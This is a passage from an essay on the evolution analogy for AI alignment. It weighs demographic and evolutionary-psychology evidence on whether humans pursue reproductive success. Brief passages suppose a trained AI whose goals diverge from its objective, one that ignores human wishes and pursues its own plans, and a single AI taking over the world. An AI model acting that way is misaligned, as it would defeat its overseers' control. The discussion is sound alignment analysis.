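The breeder is optimising for paleness, and the two fitness figures show how strongly she favours it. If she had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness, so it would be odd to say that she is optimising for fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this view. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of them. The basic theory of evolution can therefore do without the word "fitness".

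In the wild, the favoured trait keeps changing. Soot from English factories made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, pale ones took over again. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote then becomes wasteful too, and once selection has removed it, a toxin-maker can invade again. The critics conclude that selection had no constant target that humans could have adopted as their goal. Developers can reward the same thing throughout training, so they should expect a better result.

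Defenders of the analogy have replied that the breeder is a misleading example. She chooses a colour first, and the pale moths have more offspring because of her choice. In nature, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. The traits that selection favours change with the environment, but they always help the organism survive and reproduce. One could even describe the changing pressures as a single constant pressure in favour of a rule such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm", much as some animals change their coats with the seasons.

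A second reply is that the behavior rewarded in AI training can change too. Reinforcement learning often trains many agents by having them play against one another. A system that learns Go this way may at first earn rewards for a trick that beats weak players, but the rewards stop once its opponents learn to defend against it. The critics answer that the system is still rewarded for winning, and that a won board looks much the same throughout training. They think the bacteria are more like a player who is first rewarded for winning and later for losing.

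I think the defenders have the stronger argument. For bacteria, making a toxin is a tactic, like a trick in Go. The equivalent of winning is leaving more descendants, which selection never penalised. Fitness does measure the strength of selection, but that doesn't help the critics, because the reward in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning also multiplies a change to the system.

The two cases still differ because the rules of Go define a win before anyone plays, and a program can check a board against them. A training run can therefore fail at its own objective, for example if a programming error makes the system lose more often. Fitness has no such independent standard. Apart from chance, the fitter variants are by definition the ones that spread, so selection cannot fail to favour fitness. It is therefore a little unfair to compare humans with a standard that evolution would have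 met whatever it produced.

The process that made humans also made every other living thing. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled points out that if we ask what evolution selects for across all of life, bacteria and trees arguably count for more than humans do. One creature that can understand fitness and does not pursue it is still enough to show that an optimising process's objective and its product's goals can differ, but it is weaker evidence about what such processes usually produce.

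### What counts as a copy of a gene

Popular versions of the analogy sometimes describe natural selection's objective as making as many copies as possible of a particular molecule. This confuses two meanings of "gene". A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA, while a Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, meaning whatever parents pass on that makes their offspring resemble them. In ordinary organisms, Mendelian genes depend on molecular genes, but selection acts on differences in inheritance.

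Selection does not favour copies of the DNA molecule for their own sake. If it did, bodies ought to be full of spare DNA, which takes few resources to make, but organisms generally carry no more copies than they need, and some cells get rid of theirs. Human red blood cells discard the nucleus, which contains their DNA, before they enter the bloodstream. Selection does not act against this, because red blood cells do not reproduce. There are exceptions, such as stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, but extra copies of an ordinary gene do not help it spread if they never reach a new organism.

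A person who filled a warehouse with laboratory copies of their own DNA would not increase their fitness, so people's lack of interest in doing this is not evidence that they neglect what selection favoured. The fair test is whether people want descendants, or relatives with descendants, and many do.

The distinction also complicates Soares's example of parents who would still love their children after a move to silicon bodies. If those children had children who inherited their traits, something very like Mendelian inheritance would continue, and the parents' love would not obviously have diverged from it.

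### The analogy without a literal objective

Defenders of the analogy can drop the word "objective" and restate the first premise as the claim that selection favoured versions of genes whose bearers, in the conditions of the time, passed on more copies to later generations. Neither side of the dispute over inclusive fitness denies this.

The modest conclusion that a gap is possible still holds after this change. It requires a process that filters its products by some criterion, and a product that understands the criterion but does not adopt it. Soares's argument about growing capability also holds, because the sweet tooth example works whether or not evolution had an objective.

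Human evolution is weaker evidence that the goals of trained AI systems will be unpredictable. Human desires may be hard to predict partly because the selection pressures on our ancestors kept changing, and developers can avoid that problem by keeping the training objective fixed.

Doubts about whether natural selection has an objective most weaken the claim that a trained system's goals will probably differ from its training objective. Inclusive fitness is not the very exact and very simple loss function that Yudkowsky has described. Specialists disagree about how to define it when the effects of behaviour do not simply add together, and nothing in nature ever calculated it. If it were exact and simple, humans would have failed to adopt even a perfectly clear objective, and a trained system would have little chance of adopting a vaguer one. As it is, the human case is weak evidence about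 how often a system will fail to adopt an objective that its developers wrote down in advance and kept constant.

Developers sometimes change an AI system's objective during training, as when a large language model moves from predicting text to earning a reward model's scores. The language model's objective is more explicit than anything in evolution, but much messier than winning at Go.

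## Do humans fail to pursue reproductive success?

The argument's second premise, that humans do not pursue inclusive fitness, combines two claims. The psychological claim is that people do not aim to spread their genes, and the behavioural claim is that they have fewer descendants than they could. Birth rates are direct evidence about the behavioural claim but only indirect evidence about the psychological one.

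### The demographic transition

As a country grows richer, its death rate falls first and its birth rate later. Demographers call this the demographic transition. Between the two declines, the population grows quickly because parents still have large families and most of the children now survive. Once the birth rate falls, growth slows, and the population may eventually shrink.

A population with low mortality needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. In 2023 the world average was about 2.3, but South Korea's was about 0.7. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, note that more than half of the world's people already lived in populations with fertility below replacement, and that the lowest birth rates on record coincide with unprecedented prosperity. If people turned their resources into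 descendants, we would expect high birth rates now, when people have more resources than ever.

Human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection, assumed that individuals use favourable conditions to increase their genetic share of the next generation. In *Social versus reproductive success*, Vining (1986) reviewed data from modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, more success and higher test scores had fewer children. He called this conflict the field's central theoretical problem. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and Vining pointed out that sociobiologists mostly cited those people to support their assumption.

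Later data only partly support Vining's pattern. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that Chilean women in higher social positions had fewer children. But according to *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 had more children if they scored higher on the army's cognitive tests. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers, so differences between families cannot explain the result. The lowest scorers had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and the highest scorers had 0.14 more.

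The effect in the Swedish results is too small to support the sociobiologists' assumption. Men with high ability had only an extra seventh of a child on average, and a man who used his advantages to spread his genes could have many more children than that.

### Whether small families pay off later

A parent with a small family can still have high fitness. A mother with eight children, only two of whom live to have families, may end up with fewer grandchildren than a mother with four children who all do. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and the quality of offspring, where "quality" means the offspring's own chance of reproducing. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of the trade-off among eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finns, whose clergy had to keep accurate records of births and deaths.

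Some theorists proposed that modern parents benefit from the same trade-off over a longer period. Parents of two can give each child a better education and a larger inheritance than parents of many can. If those advantages pass from one generation to the next, the small family might eventually have more descendants than the large one. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* observes that many early studies of low fertility examined only whether this was possible in theory, not what people did.

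Goodman and colleagues tested the idea on 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants to the end of 2009, by which time many of the great-grandchildren had been born. They compared school marks, university entrance and family income across the generations, along with survival to age 16, marriage and number of children.

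The youngest descendants had not finished having children, so a simple count would have been misleading. Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect at Sweden's 2009 birth and death rates. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original member of the study, then summed across descendants. For example, a grandson who could expect 1.2 more children would add 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 to his grandparent's estimated fitness.

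Growing up in a small family did bring social advantages. People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university and had higher incomes. Some of the advantage reached their grandchildren, but it shrank with each generation. The size of the original family explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the people born in Uppsala, 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

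Having fewer children did not lead to more descendants. Later generations of small families were no more likely to survive or marry than those of larger families, and they did not have more children. Estimated fitness rose linearly with the number of children a person had, with no sign of levelling off even for the largest families. The people born in Uppsala had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

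The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84. Some of this correlation is automatic, because people with more children have more chances of having grandchildren. It is more informative that the relationship was linear, since a delayed benefit of small families would have made it curve.

The study does not show what would have happened if the same people had had more children. Healthier couples, for instance, may have had both larger families and more fertile offspring. The study also leaves out nieces and nephews, so it undercounts the inclusive fitness of anyone who helped raise a sibling's children. A benefit might still appear after many more generations, but it would depend on a social advantage that was already fading after three.

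Goodman and colleagues think their results fit a proposal by the anthropologist Kaplan. He suggests that humans evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to limit their families for the sake of these goals, because wealth and status used to be good predictors of whether children would survive and reproduce. In modern Sweden nearly every child survives anyway, so the same striving now reduces fitness. This would be an example of mismatch, in which an evolved trait has harmful or fitness-reducing results in an environment unlike the one that shaped it.

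The behavioural claim therefore looks well supported for rich modern societies. Evidence from pre-industrial Finland suggests that it does not hold for all of human history, since having fewer children than possible may once have been the better strategy.

### Wanting children and wanting descendants

Many people want children for their own sake, and some go through years of fertility treatment to have one. This desire is close to a desire for fitness, but adoption and sperm donation show the difference. A man who aimed at fitness would donate sperm as often as he could, even though donating gives him no child to raise. He would have no reason to adopt a stranger's baby, because the child would not be his genetic descendant.

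*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) is a dialogue between Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, and a pseudonymous writer, TekhneMakre. TekhneMakre points out that men are rarely very interested in donating sperm. Cannell replies that some men go to great lengths to donate for little or no pay, and that a few have committed serious crimes to father children this way. TekhneMakre accepts that such men probably do aim at something like fitness, as may women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thinks there are very few such people.

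Cannell also mentions Elon Musk, who has many children without seeming to pursue fitness consciously. TekhneMakre answers that Musk could have far more if he tried, through sperm donation. The two claims differ, since someone can have drives that tend to produce an unusual number of descendants and still not use the most effective methods.

Cannell's historical argument is better. European nobles talked constantly of bloodlines, and he suspects a deep drive to procreate was at work. They certainly cared about heirs, but much of what they wanted to preserve was a name, a title and an estate, which could be passed on without a genetic descendant. Roman aristocrats regularly adopted adult men to carry on their families.

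Soares asks a harsher question than the one about giving up the enjoyment of scenery. Would the reader agree to die now and be replaced by something made of the same atoms that would spread the reader's genes as effectively as those atoms could? For someone who cared only about fitness, this would be close to the best offer imaginable, but nearly everyone would presumably find it horrible. Thought experiments are weak evidence about how people behave but reasonable evidence about what they value, and this one agrees with the evidence from sperm donation. The psychological claim is true of almost everyone.

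### Selection on family size today

Natural selection still acts on humans, and *Measuring selection in contemporary human populations* (Stearns et al., 2010) reviews how researchers measure it. They need records of people's lifetime number of children, measurements of the traits being studied, and estimates of how far those traits run together in families. In some populations, selection favours having a first child earlier, reaching menopause later and having lower cholesterol.

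Actual evolutionary change can be noticeable over a few generations. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes a historical Canadian population in which age at first birth fell by about three years over 140 years in response to selection. These people lived in a stable environment where large families were the norm, so genetic differences had a good chance to show.

A changing environment can easily alter a trait faster than selection does. Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016), in *When genes and environment disagree*, discuss Beauchamp's finding that selection in the United States has been working against genetic variants linked to more education. His estimate amounts to about one and a half months less schooling per generation. Over the same period, Americans came to spend much longer in education because schools and jobs changed.

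These findings show that people in rich countries pursue some things, such as education, that reduce their fitness. They also show that natural selection is still acting on humans, so it might correct this shortfall in fitness.

### How long low fertility could last

Suppose that 5 per cent of women have three children each and the other 95 per cent have 1.5. Every child survives, half are girls, and daughters have as many children as their mothers did. Starting from 100 women, the five with large families have 7.5 daughters between them and the other 95 have about 71. If h is the share of women with large families in one generation, their share in the next is

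2h / (1 + h).

Inheritance in real families is less reliable. Suppose that only a fraction k of the daughters from large families have large families themselves, and that the others have 1.5 children like everyone else. The share in the next generation is then

2kh / (1 + h).

| Generation | Women remaining from 100 (k = 1) | Large-family share, k = 1 | Large-family share, k = 0.8 | Large-family share, k = 0.6 |
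|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 79 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 2 | 65 | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 57 | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| 4 | 55 | 46% | 22% | 8% |
| 5 | 61 | 63% | 29% | 9% |

With perfect inheritance, the minority makes up more than half of the population by the fifth generation, or after roughly 150 years. The population shrinks by nearly half before it starts to grow again. Someone looking only at the first three generations would think the species was dying out, even though the women whose descendants will reverse the decline are there from the beginning.

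Weaker inheritance slows the spread of women with large families and lowers the share of the population they finally reach. If 80 per cent of their daughters follow them, they do not pass half the population until the ninth generation, and their share levels off at 60 per cent. If 60 per cent do, their share never exceeds 20 per cent, and the population eventually shrinks by about a tenth in every generation. In this model the share levels off at 2k − 1, where k is the fraction of daughters who follow their mothers, so women with large families become the majority only if more than three-quarters of their daughters follow them. If half or fewer do, the group eventually disappears.

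In practice, family size appears to be inherited fairly weakly. In the Uppsala study, people from families of seven or more had only 0.05 of a standard deviation more children than people from families of one or two, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was small partly because more people from the large families died young. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France the link between parents' and children's family sizes was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s, although most studies of other rich countries have found that the link has stayed stable or grown stronger.

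National averages may hide small groups in which inheritance is much stronger. Two readers disagreed about this in the comments on Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). One expected low-fertility groups to disappear and high-fertility groups such as the Amish to replace them. The other replied that such groups differ from their neighbours more in culture than in biology, and that culture is open to outside influence. Birth rates have fallen as countries developed, and this has affected every community to some extent.

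Birth rates do not often recover by other means either. According to *Downside of Fertility*, the few sustained rises in recent history followed severe economic downturns or major wars. When Romania suddenly banned abortion in 1967, births rose sharply, but the rise did not last.

Whether low fertility is temporary therefore depends on how reliably children from large families have large families themselves, and on whether the environment stays the same for long enough. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* raises the related question of whether evolved drives produce enough children only in conditions close enough to ancestral ones. The decline in births since people gained control over reproduction suggests that this may be so, but five generations of good contraception would be a much better test than two or three.

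Even a complete recovery in birth rates would not give people the goal of reproductive success. Selection would favour anything that leads to more children, such as a greater love of babies, a sense of religious duty or carelessness with contraception. The descendants of today's large families could have five children each and still not care about their genes, for reasons examined in a later section.

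### Whether eight billion people are a success

Cannell denies that human evolution is a case of failure. He measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define a species, and he puts humans at more than 10,000 times the typical great ape species. He argues that Soares is criticising one detail of the design, the lack of a conscious aim at fitness, while ignoring an excellent score. Evolution gave humans many overlapping drives instead of a single explicit aim, which Cannell thinks a brain running on 20 watts could not have used successfully.

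His argument is about the effect that human minds have had on the world as a whole. For about 10,000 years people have reshaped the world according to their desires, and in that time the human population has grown enormously. If those desires had been badly at odds with fitness, he argues, fitness should have collapsed. This argument does not need every individual to reproduce. In many species most individuals never do, and selection could not work if they all reproduced equally.

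Cannell also asks why there are no ruins left by earlier intelligent species that became too clever to reproduce. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find some. Their absence is weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have built a technological civilisation, so we know of no other cases in which this failure could have occurred. Cannell acknowledges that the sample is biased, because nobody would be here to discuss the question if our own ancestors had stopped reproducing.

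TekhneMakre first objects to the measure. Selection within a species favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, and a gene's share can rise while mean fitness falls, as with the cooperators and defectors. Growth in the human population did not by itself raise any human gene's share. Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans score well on any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre accepts that selection between species exists but thinks it contributed very little to the design of humans.

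The second objection is about why the population grew. People developed technology for many purposes, and it gave them power, which for a time also meant more copies of their genes. TekhneMakre argues that this growth is weak evidence of what people want, because almost any goal would have led a capable species to seek power. What people do once they are secure is better evidence, and many of them then use contraception although they could afford to raise more children. TekhneMakre adds that he would be revolted by a humanity made up entirely of copies of himself, and that he hopes the era in which DNA copies increase will end.

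Cannell calls part of this argument circular, because describing human success as temporary assumes that it will end, and the record so far contains no collapse. TekhneMakre answers that people's stated intentions are part of the record too. This seems right about people's aims, but intentions are a poor guide to how many people there will be in 500 years.

The demographic transition partly supports each view. The population grew so large mainly because fewer people died, while birth rates were level or falling. But this growth was not an accident, since people developed medicine and sanitation partly to keep their children alive. Selection favoured that desire, though the people who had it were not aiming at fitness.

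Soares had answered a similar objection the year before, that natural selection cannot want anything, so nobody can say whether it would have preferred many descendants or many copies of a genome. He agreed but was not reassured. He wrote that even if evolution had been able to tell us clearly what it wanted, we would not particularly care. An AI might likewise notice that human wishes are not fully coherent and carry on with its own plans.

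TekhneMakre conceded during the dialogue that evolution has no preferences about the long-run future, so humans cannot be "misaligned" with it in the way that an AI could be misaligned with its developers. He proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a powerful selection process favours one thing and produces a general planner that pursues another. Cannell did not accept that evolution lacks a utility function, a ranking of outcomes that an optimiser tries to satisfy. He granted that individual humans generally do not mentally optimise for fitness, but called this claim uninteresting.

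The two sides therefore agree about most of the facts but judge them by different standards. Humans are among the most successful large mammals ever if success is measured by population size. But people in rich countries fall far short of the reproductive success they could achieve, as the Uppsala study shows, and almost nobody has inclusive fitness as a goal.

The second yardstick, the best achievable result, is defined only for one person, given what others do, because not everyone can increase their share of the gene pool at once. Soares also mentions the reasonable objection that no small change to human psychology would raise a person's fitness dramatically, because evolution would already have made it. This is plausible for the conditions in which humans evolved, but much less so now that a slightly greater enthusiasm for donating sperm could give a man dozens of extra children.

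How to judge whether humans pursue reproductive success depends on what the evolution analogy is meant to show. If the conclusion is that a trained system's goal may differ from its training objective, probably will differ, or will be hard to predict, the relevant human evidence is what people aim at. By that standard, the second premise holds. A large population does not count against it, because people can reproduce successfully while aiming at other things, just as an agent in CoinRun can collect every coin during training while aiming for the right-hand end of the level.

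The claim that a gap between goal and objective becomes harmful as capability grows is about outcomes, so Cannell's yardstick of population size is relevant to it. Humans became vastly more capable, and for thousands of years their numbers rose. That is some evidence against the view that such a gap quickly ruins the objective once capability increases. The evidence is weaker for the most recent period, in which the people with the most control over their own reproduction have often used it to have fewer children. If every woman in the world had 1.5 children, the population would fall to about a tenth of its size in eight generations, and humans would then be failing by Cannell's yardstick without any change in their aims. The case is limited as proof because someone who chooses the yardstick and the date after seeing the outcome can reach either conclusion.

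Cannell's optimism about AI also depends on there being many AI systems. He argues that individual differences average out in a large population, so humanity can score well on fitness even though many humans ignore it. He accepts that this comparison would not hold if a single AI suddenly took over the world, which he considers unlikely. He likens that case to one medieval person gaining control of everything by magic, and estimates a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness.

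## Evolutionary explanations of human desires and their critics

Almost nobody aims at inclusive fitness, so writers who use the evolution analogy also try to explain what people want instead, and why. They say, for example, that people like ice cream because their ancestors needed sugar and fat, and that people want sex because it used to lead to children. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about how much evidence such explanations need. Critics call an explanation a just-so story if it fits the known trait but nobody has tested it against rival explanations. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the leopard got his spots and the camel his hump.

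### Gould and Lewontin's criticism

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979), the best-known attack on these explanations, begins with the dome of St Mark's cathedral in Venice. The dome stands on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at right angles they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. A dome built this way must have spandrels, whether or not anyone decorates them. Artists filled each one at St Mark's with a mosaic that fits so well that a visitor might think the architect made the space to hold the picture.

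Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing an animal into traits and assuming that selection designed each one for some job. The division itself can mislead. The human chin, for example, looks like a single trait with a purpose, but it results from two regions of the jaw growing together. Gould and Lewontin also objected that when a trait turns out to be poorly designed, biologists explain it as a compromise with some other trait, and so treat even flaws as products of selection.

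Gould and Lewontin objected most to what happened when an explanation failed. The zoologist David Barash had placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked both the model and their own mates the first time, but were much calmer the later times. Barash reasoned that a rival is most dangerous before there are eggs, because afterwards he can no longer father them. Gould and Lewontin thought the males might have recognised the model. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs appeared, but he did not.

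Other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species and found that males never attacked their mates. They kept the explanation and suggested that replacement females were scarcer in their species, so a male had to treat his mate with more respect. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can contradict it.

They wanted biologists to consider several rivals to adaptation:

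- **Drift** is change in gene frequencies by chance. A new mutation that gives an advantage of s has a probability of only about 2s of spreading through a population, so chance eliminates a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage about 98 times in 100. In a small population, chance can also spread a slightly harmful gene.
- **By-products** come along with something else that selection favoured. *Tyrannosaurus* had tiny front legs, and its ancestors had longer ones. The legs may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. The animal probably used them for something, but that use would not explain why they shrank.
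- **Developmental constraint** limits what selection has to choose from. Early stages of an embryo are hard to alter without ruining later ones, and a lineage keeps much of its old body plan. Humans walk upright on a skeleton that evolved mostly for four legs.

Gould and Lewontin added that people can also fit their surroundings through learning, which writers on human behaviour often confuse with genetic adaptation. They still considered selection the most important cause of evolution. Gould later said, in remarks published by Edge, that their paper attacked only the idea that selection explains everything about organisms. The biologist Queller (1995) parodied the paper's title in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* and criticised the paper as a work of rhetoric.

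### How evolutionary psychologists test their hypotheses

Evolutionary psychology, which developed around the work of Tooby, Cosmides and Symons, treats the mind as a collection of mechanisms that evolved to solve recurring problems. Confer, Easton and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, defend the field against the charge of telling just-so stories. They use Tooby and Cosmides's division of traits into adaptations, by-products and noise. A fear of dangerous snakes is an adaptation, a fear of harmless snakes is a by-product, and a rare fear of sunlight is noise. The field therefore recognises, at least in theory, some of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives to adaptation. Gould and Lewontin had anticipated this defence, and complained that biologists accept the alternatives in principle but ignore them in daily work.

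More importantly, Confer and colleagues argue that a good hypothesis predicts something about the mind that nobody has yet observed, so it can be shown to be wrong. Since falls are dangerous, for instance, researchers predicted that people would overestimate heights when looking down. People did judge the same distance to be 32 per cent greater from the top of a tall structure than from the bottom. Another hypothesis, that male homosexuality evolved because gay men help their relatives to raise children, implied that gay men would be more generous to nieces and nephews than other men are. Two studies found no such difference, and Confer and colleagues consider the hypothesis refuted.

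This standard is much better than Barash's, but it is stronger evidence that a mechanism exists than of why it exists. A child who learns that high places are dangerous might also come to overestimate heights. Confer and colleagues answer that learning and evolution are not competing explanations, because learning itself requires evolved machinery. That is true, but it does not show that selection favoured this particular bias. For adaptations in general, they rely on evidence of complex and efficient design. Biologists could conclude that the eye evolved for seeing without identifying the genes for it. Few human desires are as intricate as an eye, so this kind of evidence is harder to find for desires.

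Some defenders appeal to the study of other animals. Confer and colleagues cite the zoologist John Alcock's point that biologists commonly explain animal behaviour by many specialised adaptations. Why Evolution Is True's *Is evolutionary psychology worthless?* (2012) admits that the field contains some bad work, but argues that anyone who dismisses it as storytelling would have to dismiss evolutionary studies of animal behaviour too. I think this argument is right about the method, but in practice experimenters can control animals' upbringing or breed them for many generations, which they cannot do with people.

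Another difficulty is that nobody has a complete record of the conditions in which humans evolved. Tooby and Cosmides list facts that are beyond reasonable doubt: our ancestors had two sexes, chose mates, faced predators and bled when wounded. Such facts are enough to support an explanation of the fear of snakes, but not explanations that depend on how often food ran out.

### Sugar, sex and kindness

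The evolution analogy relies mostly on explanations of the taste for sugar and fat, the sex drive, and kindness. The first two are examples of mismatch. Confer and colleagues say mismatch can happen when circumstances change and a mechanism stops being useful, or when something new imitates the cue that triggers it. Pornography is an example of the second. Before there were pictures, a man who saw a naked woman was in her presence, so there was no selection for a mechanism that could tell a woman from a photograph.

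Claims of mismatch are easy to make and need separate evidence about the past. Confer and colleagues describe a treatment for depression that imitates ancestral life with exercise, sunlight, company and regular sleep. About 75 per cent of patients improved substantially, compared with 22 per cent of people on a waiting list. This result is weak evidence about evolution, since exercise and company might help regardless of how our ancestors lived.

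There is good evidence that humans evolved a liking for sweetness. Newborn babies prefer sweet liquids before they have had much chance to learn. Cats, which eat almost nothing but meat, cannot taste sugar because one of the genes for the sweet receptor no longer works. Hummingbirds descend from birds that had lost this receptor, but they evolved a new way to taste sugar when they began drinking nectar. We should expect this pattern if selection maintains the ability to taste sugar where it is useful.

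The conditions that made the taste useful are less certain. Confer and colleagues state, without testing the claim, that a taste for fat and sugar was adaptive in the past. Others propose that people like fattening foods because these resemble the autumn foods their ancestors ate to prepare for winter. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, reject this because humans spent most of their evolution in the tropics and do not show a strong yearly cycle of gaining and losing fat. Both proposals imply that people should like fattening food, so the fact that they do is not evidence for one over the other. An inherited taste also does not fully explain the desire for ice cream, since people come to want ice cream in particular by eating it.

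**Sex.** The explanation of the sex drive is the strongest of the three. Other animals' sex drive plainly doesn't depend on a wish for offspring, and Confer and colleagues propose a test of whether this is also true of humans. If men had a general motivation to reproduce, a man should stop being sexually jealous when he knows that his wife is taking the pill, because a rival could not make her pregnant. If jealousy instead responds to evolutionarily old cues, such as seeing her kiss another man, the pill should make no difference. They do not report an experiment, but few people will doubt that the man would still be jealous.

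Contraception explains how couples can have sex without having children, but not why they want small families. French birth rates began to fall around the end of the eighteenth century, long before modern contraceptives. Culture, or a desire for status of the kind Kaplan described, may be part of the explanation. The theory also does not yet explain exclusive homosexuality. Confer and colleagues acknowledge that no evolutionary explanation of it has empirical support, and that mismatch with the modern world does not account for it.

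**Kindness.** In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace kindness to sympathy, which they suggest arose as a side effect of predicting other people. Our ancestors needed to predict one another to tell friends from enemies. Other brains are complicated, but each individual had a similar brain and could use it to imagine what somebody else was feeling. People came to feel some of what they imagined, which is why they wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "one guess" and say that the real story is probably more complex.

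There are serious alternatives to this guess. Sympathy may have begun with parental care, since a mother who ignored her young's distress would lose them. In experiments, rats often learn to open a door that frees a trapped companion, although researchers disagree about whether they do it out of concern or for company. If they do it out of concern, sympathy may not need much skill at modelling minds. People can also have that skill without sympathy, as good con artists do. Selection may instead have favoured kindness directly because kind people attracted better allies. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe friendship as an echo of the need for allies.

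They also give culture a large role. They credit the Christian belief that all people are equal before God with helping to end slavery, and doubt that humanity would have reached the same view whatever its history. Of the three explanations, the one for kindness has the least evidence. People would be just as likely to wince at another person's pain if sympathy had evolved for parental care, so wincing doesn't show that prediction came first.

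### Thrifty genes and drifty genes

Obesity shows that an evolutionary explanation can be hard to test even after biologists have studied it for sixty years. Wu and Xu (2023), in *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective*, trace the debate to the geneticist James Neel. To explain diabetes, Neel proposed in 1962 that people used to suffer frequent famines, and that those with "thrifty" genes, which used food efficiently, were more likely to survive and have children. Later writers extended this to obesity, arguing that the same genes make people fat now that food is plentiful.

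The biologist John Speakman attacked this account. He argued that if famine had favoured thrifty genes for two million years, nearly everyone should have them and become obese when food is abundant, but fewer than 40 per cent of Americans are obese after fifty years of abundance. It is also unclear whether early humans were short of food. They may have had plenty of large animals to hunt, and hunter-gatherers have a more secure food supply than subsistence farmers. Some of Neel's defenders therefore suggested that the selection began with farming, when people came to depend on crops that could fail.

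That leaves only about 10,000 years. Speakman and Elmquist estimate that catastrophic famines happened about once every 150 years, which gives about 67 in that time. For a thrifty version of a gene to rise from 1 to 30 per cent of all copies over those famines, the ratio of thrifty copies to other copies would have to grow from 0.01 to 0.43, or by nearly 6 per cent in each famine. If a famine killed 10 per cent of the people without the thrifty version, it could kill only about 5 per cent of those with one copy.

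A single gene would therefore have to halve the risk of death. But at least 900 known gene variants affect obesity, most of them only slightly. Famines also kill mainly young children, who were rarely fat before modern times, and older people, who have usually had their children already. Speakman and Elmquist add that there is no evidence that famine survivors are fatter than those who die. Wu and Xu report that Speakman's own calculation put the required advantage even higher, at 15 to 21 per cent per famine.

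The nutrition researcher Andrew Prentice replied that famine also affects selection by reducing births. In two English counties, births fell by 48 per cent in the famine of 1597 and by 69 per cent in that of 1623. Speakman answered that births rise above normal after a famine, and that a sudden shortage of energy reduces fertility regardless of how much fat a woman has. Selection for fatness depends on whether fatter women had more surviving children over their lifetimes, which total birth rates do not measure.

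#### The Pacific islands

Obesity is very common on some Pacific islands, which inspired a version of Neel's account in which thin passengers starved on long voyages of settlement and fat ones survived to found the new populations. Speakman and Elmquist call this fanciful. Archaeological evidence indicates that explorers usually visited an island and returned before a well-supplied party set out to settle it.

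Geneticists then found a variant that is common in Samoa, rare elsewhere and linked to a higher body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Each step in the original explanation was plausible, and this variant seemed to be the missing thrifty gene, but it probably has little to do with storing fat. It lowers the risk of diabetes, and later research suggests that it adds lean tissue rather than fat. It may have become common because a few founders happened to carry it.

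#### Speakman's alternative

Speakman proposed that body fat has a lower and an upper limit, and that the brain resists changes only when a person crosses one. Some fat is useful during illness, when people eat little, and during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Too much fat makes an animal easier to catch. Our small ancestors of three to four million years ago lived among many predators, so selection kept their upper limit low.

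By about two million years ago, early humans were larger, lived in groups and had tools, and they eventually had fire. Predators became much less of a threat, so mutations that raised the upper limit on body fat no longer did much harm and accumulated by chance. Some people inherited many of these mutations and others few. Speakman called this the drifty gene hypothesis. It explains why many people stay thin in a world full of cheap food, which Neel's hypothesis has trouble explaining.

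The hypothesis also fits the amounts of fat people carry. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men carry enough fat to survive about three weeks without food and women about six. Some very obese patients have lived for more than a year without eating, under medical supervision. No known illness or seasonal shortage would require so large a reserve, so explaining why people store some fat does not by itself explain obesity.

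But an explanation that appeals to chance can be a just-so story too. Other biologists objected that weapons and fire reduced the danger from predators without removing it. They also argued that the two limits should move together when conditions change, which would alter the predictions. Speakman revised his model to give illness a larger role. Wu and Xu complain that the revised version includes several quantities nobody can measure, and that its predictions depend on the values chosen for them.

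#### What the genes show

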